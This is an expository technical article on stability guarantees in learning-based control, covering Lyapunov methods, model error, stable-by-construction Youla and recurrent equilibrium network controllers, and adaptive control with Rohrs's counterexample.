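# Global stability guarantees and the avoidance of unreliable regions in learning-based control

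## What a stability guarantee says about a learned model

Learning-based control is the design of controllers for physical systems, such as robots, drones and vehicles, using models or control rules that a computer fits to recorded data. It uses machine learning for the fitting and control theory for proofs about how a system behaves under a controller. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues report in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) that one series of conference sessions on the subject has drawn 182 papers from over 100 institutions since 2016.

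A fitted model is usually wrong somewhere. A controller that relies on it may push the real system into states where the predictions no longer hold, and a modest error can then cause a fall or a collision. Some control theorists look for a proof that the real system will settle at its target from every starting state. Others work out where the model is unreliable and keep the system away from those regions. Much research lies between these approaches and proves convergence for a limited region before trying to enlarge it. Comparing them requires knowing what a stability proof covers, especially whether it applies to the real system or only to the model.

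### The system, the model and the error between them

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment: for a pendulum, its angle and its angular speed. The input u is whatever the controller can set, such as the torque of a motor. Most work on learned models treats time as a series of steps, and the true dynamics f carry the present state and input to the next state:

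xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), or for short x⁺ = f(x, u).

A controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule u = π(x) that sets the input u based on the state x. The system and controller together form the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). Open-loop control uses inputs fixed in advance, so it cannot correct deviations.

Nobody knows f exactly. The designer has a learned model f̂ instead, which Schoellig and colleagues write as the sum of a nominal part, from prior knowledge such as the laws of mechanics, and a part that comes from data. Without prior knowledge the nominal part is simply zero. The model error is the gap between the next state that the model predicts and the one that the real system reaches:

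e(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u).

This error varies with the state and the input. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) note in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that most models are accurate locally and become less accurate as the state grows. Data from one part of the state space do not by themselves determine the error in another. Any guarantee therefore has to come from the assumptions and structure that the designer puts into the problem, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021).

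### Stability, attraction and invariance

The definitions below concern an equilibrium, a state that the closed loop stays in once it is there. Control theorists usually shift the coordinates so that the target equilibrium lies at x = 0.

An equilibrium is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it. In symbols, there are a radius r and a function γ, continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero ("class K" in the literature), such that

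‖xₖ‖ ≤ γ(‖x₀‖) for every step k and every start with ‖x₀‖ < r.

A frictionless pendulum that hangs straight down meets this definition. A small push produces a small swing, for ever. But the pendulum never comes to rest, and most engineers want more than that. Asymptotic stability adds convergence: the bound becomes a function β(s, k) that still increases with s but shrinks to zero as the number of steps k grows ("class KL"), so that

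‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k).

For the system x⁺ = 0.5x, a valid choice is β(s, k) = 0.5ᵏs. If the bound holds for every starting state, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

Many systems converge to a target from only some starting states. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target, {x₀ : xₖ → 0 as k → ∞}. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the continuous-time example ẋ = −x + x³, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. Near zero, the −x term dominates and moves the state toward zero. Beyond ±1, the cubic term is larger and drives the state away, so the region of attraction is the open interval from −1 to 1.

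All of this supposes an undisturbed system. A designer who has only a model can treat the model error as a disturbance w that acts on the model at each step, together with wind, friction and whatever else the model leaves out. The matching notion is input-to-state stability, which Sontag introduced in 1989, as *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) records. It requires functions β and γ of the kinds above with

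‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(sup ‖wⱼ‖),

for every starting state and every bounded disturbance, where the supremum runs over the steps before k. The effect of the start dies out. What remains depends on the largest disturbance so far, and a system under constant disturbance may settle only into a neighbourhood of the target. With no disturbance the second term vanishes and the inequality reduces to global asymptotic stability, a point that *Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) makes for systems that move in steps.

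The last definition, invariance, does not require convergence. A set S is invariant if a closed loop that starts in S stays in S at every later step. It is control-invariant if at every state in S some admissible input keeps the next state in S, a property that does not depend on which controller the designer later chooses. Tedrake's notes show how invariance can hold despite an error that shifts the equilibrium. He adds an unknown constant of size below 1/4 to ẋ = −x + x³. The resting point moves with the constant, so its exact location is unknown, but a state that starts within √(2/3), about 0.82, of zero stays within that distance.

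### Lyapunov's direct method

These definitions cover infinitely many trajectories, each infinitely long, so no simulation can check them all. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without computing trajectories. His "second", or direct, method entered control engineering through expositions such as Kalman and Bertram's (1960), which considered it the most general approach then available to the stability of dynamic systems.

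The method needs a scalar function V of the state, the Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy. For a system that moves in steps, it must satisfy two conditions:

α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖), and

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −α₃(‖x‖),

where α₁, α₂ and α₃ are class-K functions that grow without bound. Because of the first condition V is zero only at the target and positive elsewhere. Because of the second, every step lowers V by an amount that depends on how far away the state is.

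To see why this is enough, suppose a trajectory stayed at least ε from the target forever. Each step would lower V by at least α₃(ε), so after more than V(x₀)/α₃(ε) steps V would be negative, which the first condition rules out. The trajectory must therefore enter every neighbourhood of the target, and since V cannot rise again, it cannot later move far away. This argument doesn't require computing the trajectory. The decrease condition doesn't depend on time, so verifying it at a state x verifies it there for every trajectory that passes through x.

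Tedrake illustrates the point with a pendulum with friction. Its equation of motion has no practical closed-form solution, but its total energy changes at the rate −bθ̇², where b is the friction coefficient and θ̇ the angular speed. This rate is never positive. The energy briefly stops decreasing at the top of each swing, where the speed is zero, so the condition that it strictly decrease fails there. A refinement called LaSalle's theorem completes the proof, because the pendulum cannot stay at zero speed unless it is at an equilibrium.

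If the Lyapunov function V decreases only in part of the state space, the stability guarantee is local. It is usually established on a level set, the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. If V decreases at every state in this set except the target, a trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to increase. The level set is then invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues base their learning algorithm on this fact, which lets them check whether V decreases over a single step instead of checking whether whole trajectories converge.

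For a global result, V must decrease at every state except the target, and it must also grow without bound as the state does. Without the second condition, V can fall at every step while the state diverges. Take a system that halves x when |x| ≤ 1 and doubles it otherwise, and let V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴). This V is positive away from zero and falls at every step from every nonzero state. Yet a trajectory that starts at x = 2 goes to infinity, and V falls along it because V shrinks towards zero far from the target. If V grew without bound, it would eventually have to increase along any trajectory that went to infinity, so a V that always decreases would rule out such trajectories.

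The hard part is finding V. Natural candidates include energy, for mechanical systems, and the cost that a controller will still incur from a given state. Tedrake notes that a Lyapunov function is much easier to find than the optimal cost, because it may fall at any rate, while the optimal cost must fall at exactly the right rate at every state. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) restates the known result that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function of a suitable kind. Every such system therefore has one, but the result does not show how to find it.

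### A model that is right only near the target

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show how a correct proof about a model can mislead. Let the true dynamics be

x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1x³ + u.

With u = 0, the state grows by at least a fifth at each step. An engineer collects data only where |x| ≤ 1 and fits the model 1.2x + u. The model error is 0.1x³, which is at most 0.1 in this range and only about 0.01 at x = 0.5, so the fit looks good.

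The engineer now chooses the controller u = −0.7x, which makes the model's closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x. The function V = x² grows without bound as |x| does, and each step reduces it to a quarter of its value, at every state. This is a valid proof that the closed-loop model is globally asymptotically stable.

In reality the closed loop is

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.1x³ = (0.5 + 0.1x²) x.

For the real system, the same V gives V(x⁺) = (0.5 + 0.1x²)² V(x), which is smaller than V(x) exactly when x² < 5. The real system therefore converges from every initial state with |x| below √5, about 2.24. At |x| = √5 it has equilibria that the model does not have. Beyond √5, the factor in brackets exceeds one and increases with |x|, so the state diverges at an increasing rate.

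| Starting state | Next four states in the model | Next four states in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 0.60, 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 1.80, 1.48, 1.07, 0.66 |
| 2.5 | 1.25, 0.63, 0.31, 0.16 | 2.81, 3.63, 6.60, 32.1 |

The limit is the point where the model error equals the controller's margin. In the model, the controller halves the state, which leaves a margin of 0.5|x| before the next state is as large as the present one. At x = 1 the error is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, and at x = √5 the two are equal. A Lyapunov proof about a model carries over to the real system as long as the error is smaller than the margin, but the proof alone does not establish where the error reaches the margin.

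The data don't determine where the region of attraction ends either. A system with the term 0.1x⁵ instead of 0.1x³ would also stay within 0.1 of the model over the range of the data, but its region of attraction would end at about 1.50.

Input-to-state stability does not remove the problem, but it shows that the source is the unbounded model error. With the error treated as a disturbance w, the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + w, which satisfies |xₖ| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 2 sup |wⱼ|. If |w| never exceeded 0.1, the state would end up within 0.2 of the target from any start. But w = 0.1x³, which is unbounded over the real line, so bounding w requires a bound on the state, which the inequality was supposed to provide.

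### Settling, staying safe and costing little

A guarantee about a closed loop can concern stability, safety or performance. Stability means that the loop settles, and safety means that it never enters forbidden states. A performance guarantee means that its cost stays below a proven bound, often one relative to the best controller for the true system. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Brunke and colleagues list stability guarantees among the safety constraints, and Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as not leaving the region of attraction, while Schoellig and colleagues use "safety" only for constraints on states and inputs that hold at all times. The distinction matters because any one of the three can fail while another holds.

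The scalar example shows that a stable loop can be unsafe. From x = 2, the real system converges, passing through 1.80, 1.48 and 1.07. If the states between 1.4 and 1.6 are forbidden, it violates the constraint on its second step.

Safety also requires that the controller be able to keep satisfying the constraint in the future. Suppose the actuator in the example can deliver at most |u| = 1 and the constraint is |x| ≤ 2. The state 1.95 satisfies the constraint, but even the strongest available push leaves the next state at about 2.08, so a violation is already unavoidable. Only starting states up to about 1.85 are safe, and they form the largest control-invariant set within the constraint. This is why definitions of safety rest on invariance. Brunke and colleagues also rank safety guarantees by strength, from constraints that always hold, to constraints that hold with a stated probability,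 to constraints whose violation the controller's objective only penalizes.

A controller can keep a system safe without ever bringing it to its target. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study a point that moves in whatever direction the controller chooses, on a plane with one round obstacle. Their controller enforces obstacle avoidance as a hard constraint and the decrease of a Lyapunov function as a soft one. The point never hits the obstacle, but from some starting positions, including one well away from the obstacle, it comes to rest at the obstacle's edge and small pushes do not dislodge it.

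A globally stabilizing controller, which brings the system to its target from every starting state, can lose that property when engineers add a safety filter. The filter passes a proposed input if it meets a safety condition and otherwise changes it as little as possible. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that such a filter can create new equilibria on the boundary of the safe set, endless cycles, or trajectories that grow without limit. For systems in the plane with a bounded obstacle, they find that the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, so there is always at least one, though it may be a harmless saddle point that almost no trajectory reaches. They also give ways to tune the filter to avoid cycles and unbounded growth.

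Good performance can likewise go with instability if the cost function does not penalize it. If a system's state doubles at every step and the cost depends only on the size of the input, the optimal policy is to apply no input, which has zero cost but lets the state grow without bound. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) develops a general theory for such problems, in which the optimal policy may never reach the destination.

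Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning, has a similar effect. The designer multiplies the cost at step k by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant costs count for little. With γ = 0.1, the state could triple at every step and a quadratic cost would still add up to a finite sum. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) examines linear systems with quadratic costs and gives a two-dimensional example in which the optimal controller makes the loop unstable for every γ from 0.02 to 0.12. The example also shows how conservative a stability certificate can be. The loop is stable for all γ above 0.12, but one published test, which uses the optimal cost as the Lyapunov function, certifies it only from 0.97 upward, and the paper's new condition only from 0.30.

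Finally, a loop may settle only after accumulating a large deviation from its target. In the model of the scalar example, u = −0.21x gives x⁺ = 0.99x, which converges from everywhere, but the sum of the squared states is about 50 times x₀², compared with 1.33 times x₀² under u = −0.7x. The weak controller also leaves little margin for error, and on the real system it converges only from starts within about 0.32 of the target, well inside the range of the data.

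### Three positions on an unreliable model

The most ambitious guarantee is that the real system converges from every starting state, for every model error in a stated class. In the scalar example, this requires a controller that also cancels the cubic term, such as u = −0.7x − 0.1x³, and therefore a way to learn that the term exists.

A middle position is to certify a region and enlarge it as more data come in. The region is typically a level set of V on which V still decreases under the worst model error that the data and assumptions allow. Berkenkamp and colleagues do this with Gaussian-process models, which attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction.

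The third position is to define a trusted domain, the states and inputs where the model error is small enough, and to plan or steer to keep the system inside it. In the example, that means |x| ≤ 1. This excludes all the starting states between 1 and √5 from which the loop would have settled anyway.

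## Controllers that are stable by construction

A learning algorithm usually searches a family of controllers of which only some stabilize the system, so an engineer has to check the result before using it. Several groups of control theorists have built families in which every parameter setting gives a stable closed loop, including the random setting with which training begins. The learner can then minimize any cost function the engineer chooses, even one that penalizes only the control input, and nobody needs to check stability afterwards.

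If the model is exact, the guarantee is global: it holds from every starting state and for every choice of parameters.

### Reacting only to the disturbance

The construction starts from a system that is already stable, either by itself or because a base controller stabilizes it. Let f describe that stable system, base controller included. Let u be the input that the learned controller adds and w the disturbance, so that

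xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ.

At each step the learned controller does three things:

1. It measures the state xₖ.
2. It subtracts the state that the model predicted one step earlier, which leaves ŵₖ = xₖ − f̂(xₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁).
3. It passes the sequence of these differences through an operator Q, a rule with memory such as a recurrent neural network, to obtain the input uₖ = Q(ŵ₀, …, ŵₖ).

If the model is exact, the difference equals the latest disturbance, ŵₖ = wₖ₋₁. At the first step there is no earlier state to predict from, so the prediction is zero and ŵ₀ = x₀. The starting state therefore enters as one more disturbance, and a guarantee that holds for all disturbances also holds for all starting states.

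The theorems in this field define stability by the total size of a signal, which is finite if the sum of the squares, or of some other power, of its values is finite. An operator is stable if every input of finite size produces an output of finite size. Since a signal of finite size must tend to zero, a loop that is stable in this sense converges from every starting state once the disturbances die out. If the loop also has finite gain, meaning that its output is never more than a constant γ times as large as its input, then small starting states lead only to small excursions, as global asymptotic stability requires.

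### Why every stable operator is safe

With an exact model and a stable plant, the closed loop is stable exactly when Q is. The recovered disturbance ŵ does not depend on the control input, so the output of Q never feeds back into Q. Q maps the disturbance to the control input, and the two together drive the plant. If Q is stable, a disturbance of finite size gives a control input of finite size, and the stable plant turns both into a state of finite size. If Q is unstable, some disturbance of finite size produces a control input of infinite size, so the closed loop is unstable.

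Every stabilizing controller can also be written in this form. Such a controller maps each disturbance sequence to an input sequence. This map is a stable operator because the controller is stabilizing, and using it as Q recovers the original controller. Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, state both halves as a theorem, adapted from 2024 work by Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate. The name "performance boosting" refers to training Q to improve the performance of a base system that is already stable.

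Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, prove the corresponding result for controllers that measure only some output of the system. It follows that every controller that keeps a stable plant stable contains a copy of the plant's model, even if the designer wrote the controller in another form.

For linear systems, the idea dates to the mid-1970s, when Youla and colleagues, and independently Kučera, showed how to express every linear stabilizing controller in terms of a single stable system, now called the Youla parameter, Q. For a stable plant with transfer function G, which describes how the plant changes the amplitude and phase of each frequency, the controller is C = Q/(1 − GQ). Process engineers developed the same structure as "internal model control", in which a model runs alongside the plant and the controller responds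 to the difference between their outputs. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists further versions, including "disturbance feedback" in predictive control and "nature's y" in online learning.

Nonlinear versions have existed since 1982, but Galimberti and colleagues know of no extensive application of them to real systems. They suggest this is because several versions define the controller through the inverse of an operator, which complicates numerical optimization. Their own version computes the input recursively, without forming the inverse.

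### Recurrent equilibrium networks

To use the theory for learning, an engineer needs a large family of stable nonlinear operators that a computer can search. A linear system with one state variable, ξ⁺ = aξ + bŵ, illustrates how to guarantee stability during training. It is stable exactly when |a| < 1, but gradient descent on a could violate this condition. If the engineer sets a = tanh θ and trains θ instead, the system stays stable, because |tanh θ| < 1 for every real θ.

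The recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, which Revay, Wang and Manchester developed, applies the same principle to a neural network with memory. Apart from constant offsets, its equations are

ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ + B₁σ(vₖ) + B₂ŵₖ,

vₖ = C₁ξₖ + D₁₁σ(vₖ) + D₁₂ŵₖ,

uₖ = C₂ξₖ + D₂₁σ(vₖ) + D₂₂ŵₖ.

Here ξ is the memory, and σ is an activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1, such as tanh. Because v appears on both sides of the second equation, the network must solve for an equilibrium at every step, hence the name. A smooth formula turns any list of real numbers θ into matrices that make the network contracting, so two copies with different memories converge at an exponential rate when given the same inputs. A second formula also fixes a Lipschitz bound γ, so that two outputs differ by at most γ times the difference between the inputs, apart from the effect of different starting memories.

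Ordinary gradient descent then suffices. The engineer simulates the closed loop for a fixed number of steps under sampled disturbances, computes the loss, differentiates it through the simulation and updates θ to reduce it. The controller stays in the stable family however large the update is. Methods that constrain the parameters directly need a more computationally expensive correction after each update. Galimberti and colleagues point out that in plain policy-gradient methods for linear systems, the engineer must tune the step size carefully or risk a destabilizing controller.

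RENs can approximate any contracting system with a Lipschitz bound, but not every stable operator is contracting and Lipschitz. A search over RENs therefore covers fewer controllers than the theory allows, although every controller it covers is still stabilizing. Barbara and colleagues name two practical limits: solving for the equilibrium is slow in large networks, and the formula for the matrices makes it hard to build in sparse structures such as convolutions.

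### A small error in the model

An inexact model restores the feedback path that an exact one removes. Take the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w and let Q multiply the recovered disturbance by a constant, uₖ = qŵₖ. With an exact model the closed loop is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + wₖ + q wₖ₋₁.

The constant q multiplies a disturbance, not the state, so the loop is stable for every q. To keep x small, a learner would set q = −0.5, which cancels each disturbance one step after it appears in the state.

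Now suppose that the model uses the coefficient 0.6 instead of 0.5. The recovered signal becomes ŵₖ = wₖ₋₁ − 0.1xₖ₋₁, which contains the state, and the loop is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ − 0.1q xₖ₋₁ + wₖ + q wₖ₋₁.

Its behaviour without disturbances depends on the roots of the characteristic equation z² − 0.5z + 0.1q = 0. Both roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value exactly when −5 < q < 10. The operator is the same as before, yet some values of q now destabilize the system.

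A designer who doesn't know the true coefficient cannot solve this equation, and a nonlinear plant has no such equation. The usual tool is the small-gain theorem, by which a loop of stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below one, because a signal then shrinks each time it goes round. Here the gain of Q is |q|, the gain of the plant is 2, since a constant input of 1 brings the state to 2, and the gain of the model error is 0.1. The product is 0.2|q|, so the theorem guarantees that the loop is stable for |q| < 5.

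| q | Largest root, exact model | Largest root, model off by 0.1 | Does the small-gain condition certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.50 | 1.06 (unstable) | No |
| −4 | 0.50 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.89 | No |
| 12 | 0.50 | 1.10 (unstable) | No |

The condition is exact for negative q, but it rejects every q from 5 to 10, all of which are stable, because a gain measures a signal's size but not its sign.

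Even the figure of 5 depends on the true plant's gain, which the designer does not know. If the designer knows only that the error never exceeds 0.1|x|, the true coefficient could be 0.7. The state of that plant can be up to 3.33 times as large as the input, so the certified range shrinks to |q| < 3. With a coefficient of 0.7, the loop does lose stability at q = 3, so no certificate of the form |q| < c is safe with c greater than 3.

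The limits on q also depend on how the model is run. The controller above starts each prediction from the measured state, but Galimberti and colleagues simulate the model from the inputs alone, so errors accumulate. A constant input of 1 takes the true plant to 2 and the simulated model to 2.5, a gap of 0.5. Their robustness condition requires the gain of Q to be less than 1 divided by the gain of the mismatch, which here gives |q| < 2. The true limits for this version are −2 and 7.

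Feeding back the recovered disturbance still allows a much higher controller gain than feeding back the state. If u = qx, the loop passes through the whole plant, which has a gain of 2, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for |q| < 0.5. With the recovered disturbance, the loop passes only through the model error, so the allowed gain rises as the model improves.

### What the small-gain condition requires

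The guarantee now requires the model error to have finite gain, meaning that the error stays below a fixed multiple of the signal at every state and input, however far from the data. The earlier example with the cubic error 0.1x³ fails this condition because the ratio of the error to the state is 0.1x², which grows without limit. The theorem therefore allows only q = 0, and even that gives no global guarantee, because the base controller stabilizes that system only locally.

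Galimberti and colleagues prove that any stable Q keeps the loop stable, however large the difference between plant and model, provided that difference dies out for every possible input. This happens, for example, when a stable linear model starts from the wrong initial state, because the effect of the initial state fades over time.

### Youla-REN and partial measurements

Barbara and colleagues use the name Youla-REN for a Youla parameterization combined with a REN. It also covers systems where the controller cannot measure the full state. An observer supplies the prediction by running a model and correcting it with the measurements, and Q acts on the difference between the actual and predicted measurements.

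They want the whole closed loop to be contracting. They argue that convergence to one known equilibrium is not enough for reinforcement learning, where a controller has to work under conditions that may not occur in its training data. For linear systems, and for nonlinear systems with full state measurement and an exact model, they prove that the form covers exactly the contracting, Lipschitz closed loops.

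When a system is nonlinear, only partly measured and subject to unknown disturbances, contraction can fail even with a perfect model. Barbara and colleagues give the counterexample x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + w, with an observer that copies these dynamics and a steep but stable Q. Under a constant disturbance of 2, two trajectories with different starting values never converge to each other. The absolute value makes the observer's error depend on the input, which reopens a feedback path from Q's output to its input. The states remain bounded, though. The researchers prove in general that the trajectories end up in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a radius proportional to the largest disturbance.

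They test the method on three simulated systems. The first is nonlinear with three states, and its cost function penalizes input, heavily above a soft limit. Applying no input minimizes this cost but leaves the system unstable. Across ten random seeds, the Youla-REN reduces the cost well below that of the base controller, and the loop stays stable even though the cost does not reward stability.

The second system is a textbook linear problem whose optimal controller is very close to unstable ones. Barbara and colleagues train on 100-second runs and compare the Youla-REN with a residual controller, which feeds raw measurements to the same kind of network. The Youla-REN converges smoothly to a nearly optimal cost, while the residual controller never gets near it and passes through unstable policies during training. Two of the residual controller's later versions appear stable over the 100-second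 training horizon but become unstable in longer runs.

The third experiment includes model error. It uses a linearized cart with a ten-metre pole whose mass is unknown but lies between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The designers tune a linear base controller to a nominal mass of 0.2 kg and choose its filter so that the controller stabilizes the system for every mass in the range. They then compute how strongly the added input can affect the observer's prediction error, and use the small-gain theorem to set the REN's Lipschitz bound. A frequency filter lets the network react more strongly to fast motions than to slow ones.

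The resulting controller is stable over the full range of masses, and its performance is very close to that of a time-invariant linear controller designed with knowledge of the mass. A residual controller with a standard recurrent network performs well over most of the range but becomes unstable when the pole is light. Black-box networks without a base controller do not reliably learn to stabilize the system, and the best of them performs similarly to the stable controller only after many more rounds of training.

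Barbara and colleagues also remove or replace one component at a time. Cost rises when Q is linear and when the filter is missing, but it rises most when a residual structure replaces the Youla structure under the same kind of certificate. This is because the settings listed in the paper's table allow the Youla controller to react about 227 times as strongly as the residual one at any frequency. Its Lipschitz bound is 1.7, compared with 0.15 for the residual controller, and the two filters differ in scale by a factor of 20.

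These results are good evidence that the structure helps when the designer can calculate the model error. In the third system, the dynamics are linear and a single physical parameter varies over a known range, so the calculation is routine. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that longer training and more tuning might also produce stable black-box controllers, though without a guarantee.

### Collisions and constraints

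A controller that is stable by construction still has to learn to avoid collisions. Galimberti and colleagues simulate two robots, modelled as point masses with nonlinear drag, that a simple base controller pulls towards their targets. In one task the robots pass through a narrow corridor, and in the other they visit three waypoints in a prescribed order. The training loss covers 100 time steps and penalizes collisions. Under the base controller alone, the robots reach their targets but collide. After training they avoid each other and the obstacles, and the theorem guarantees that they still converge to their targets beyond the 100-step training horizon. The paper shows plotted trajectories but gives no collision rate over a larger set of trials.

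In the corridor task, the controller's model assumes a fixed starting position, but the real robots start from random ones. This kind of error decays over time, so the experiment doesn't test a lasting error in the dynamics.

A penalty in the cost function only discourages collisions. Giacomelli and colleagues add explicit limits on states and inputs and keep the same family of stable controllers. They give each simulated trajectory an auxiliary copy and repeat three steps. Gradient descent first updates the controller to lower the cost and bring its trajectories closer to the copies. The algorithm then moves each copy to the nearest trajectory that satisfies the limits. Finally, it adjusts multipliers that increase the penalty wherever the controller's trajectories and their copies still differ.

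The engineer can stop this procedure at any round and keep the stability guarantee. However, the constraints hold on the sampled training trajectories only if the disagreement shrinks to zero, and Giacomelli and colleagues do not prove that it does. In their simulations, the method violates the limits less than soft penalties do but behaves more conservatively. A controller from this procedure still needs a separate safety check.

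### Generating the operator with a diffusion model

The guarantee also depends on how the learner produces Q. Cercola, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *Generative design of stabilizing controllers with diffusion models*, train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data, to generate Youla parameters. They generate 200,000 pairs of a stable second-order linear plant and a stabilizing controller. The network takes the six coefficients of a plant and two performance targets, for settling time and sensitivity to disturbances, and returns the six coefficients of Q.

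Cercola and colleagues draw 15 controllers for each of 1,000 new plants and report success on 95.3%. Their criterion compares each target with the mean of the 15 results and allows a margin of two standard deviations, so a generator with more scattered results passes more easily. It also doesn't test stability directly. Every Q in the training data is stable, but the network doesn't guarantee that a new sample will be, and the paper itself refers to a "high probability of stabilization". For a linear Q with three denominator coefficients, an engineer can check stability after training by computing two roots, a step that a REN makes unnecessary.

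### What the designer must know beforehand

Training can skip stability checks only because the designer starts with a base controller that stabilizes the real system, or with a system that is stable without one. If the base controller stabilizes the system only in a limited region, the theorems give no global guarantee for any Q. When the controller cannot measure the full state, the designer also needs a good observer, which requires a good model.

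The second requirement is a bound on the gain of the model error. Galimberti and colleagues concede that this gain would probably be unknown in practice, and suggest lowering the gain of Q until the loop becomes stable. This procedure has a safe end point, since Q = 0 leaves only the base controller. But every failed attempt is an unstable run of the real system, which the guarantee was meant to prevent. Barbara and colleagues describe finding tight bounds for complex systems such as robots as future work. Whether data can ever supply such a bound depends on what the designer may assume. Adaptive control partly avoids this question by assuming a known form for the error and adjusting the unknown parameters while the system runs.

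## Adaptive control and certificates that cover every starting state

Control theorists have worked on adaptive controllers for about seventy years, as Annaswamy (2021) recounts in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. An adaptive controller can start with badly wrong parameters and still bring the system to its target from every starting state, if the assumed form of the dynamics is right. Global results also exist for linear systems, where a model fitted near the target holds everywhere, and for nonlinear systems whose designer can prove that a Lyapunov function decreases at every state.

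### Adapting to an error of known form

Take the continuous-time system ẋ = θx³ + u. The designer knows that the nonlinearity is cubic but does not know the constant θ. With θ in hand, the input u = −x − θx³ would leave ẋ = −x, which converges from everywhere. The adaptive controller uses an estimate θ̂ instead and updates it from the state:

u = −x − θ̂x³,

dθ̂/dt = γx⁴,

where γ > 0 sets the speed of adaptation. The closed loop is ẋ = −x + (θ − θ̂)x³. To prove that it converges, take a Lyapunov function that includes both the state and the error of the estimate:

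V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ).

Its rate of change is

V̇ = xẋ − (θ − θ̂)(dθ̂/dt)/γ = −x² + (θ − θ̂)x⁴ − (θ − θ̂)x⁴ = −x².

The update rule makes the two terms with the unknown θ cancel at every state x and for every value of the estimate θ̂. V also grows without bound in both x and θ̂, so the result is global. V never increases, so x and θ̂ stay bounded. The integral of x² over all time is at most the initial value of V, and x cannot change arbitrarily fast, so x tends to zero.

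The estimate need not reach the true value, because it stops changing once the state has settled. For example, when θ = 1, γ = 1 and the estimate starts at 0, the loop without adaptation would be Tedrake's example ẋ = −x + x³, whose region of attraction runs from −1 to 1. With adaptation, the state converges from both x = 0.5 and x = 2. From x = 0.5, it decays so quickly that the estimate stops near 0.02. From x = 2, the state first climbs to about 2.14, and the estimate overshoots the true value and ends near 2.7.

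V also ensures that the state's magnitude never exceeds √(x₀² + (θ − θ̂₀)²/γ), which is 2.24 for the start at 2. With slower adaptation (γ = 0.01), the bound rises to 10.2.

The proof fails if the true nonlinearity has another form. If the real system has an additional term 0.01x⁵ and the controller is unchanged, then V̇ = −x² + 0.01x⁶, which is positive for |x| above 3.16. The loop still converges from many starting states beyond that point, because the estimate keeps rising and the cubic correction grows with it. From starting states beyond about 70, however, the quintic term exceeds the correction and the state diverges. A designer who does not know about this term cannot locate the boundary.

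With a constant disturbance d, the state can no longer rest at zero, so x⁴ stays positive and the estimate rises forever, eventually in proportion to t^(3/7). The rising gain does no harm in this system and even pushes the state closer to zero. But a real system usually has some lag between the controller's command and its effect, and then a gain that rises without limit eventually makes the system unstable.

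### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved global asymptotic stability for several adaptive algorithms that control unknown linear systems. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper bound on the number of the system's poles, each corresponding to one mode of its response, and exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists similar conditions for discrete-time systems: the designer must know the delay, bounds on the model's order and the sign of one coefficient.

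Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, slightly violated these assumptions. The designer models the plant as 2/(s + 1), which has one pole, but the real plant also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds two well-damped modes that decay about fifteen times as fast as the modeled one. The controller sets u = k_y y + k_r r, where y is the output and r is the command, and adapts both gains to make the output follow the reference model 3/(s + 3).

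With fixed gains, the one-pole model is stable for every negative k_y. The real plant loses stability when k_y falls below about −17, where it starts to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second. Nothing in the adaptation law keeps k_y above this limit.

| Command r | Disturbance on the output | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
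| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift of k_y |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Unstable after a long drift of k_y |

At 16.1 radians per second, the fast modes delay the response by half a cycle (180 degrees), so the controller's correction reinforces the oscillation it should remove. The loop remains stable under a command at 8 radians per second, where the lag is only 133 degrees.

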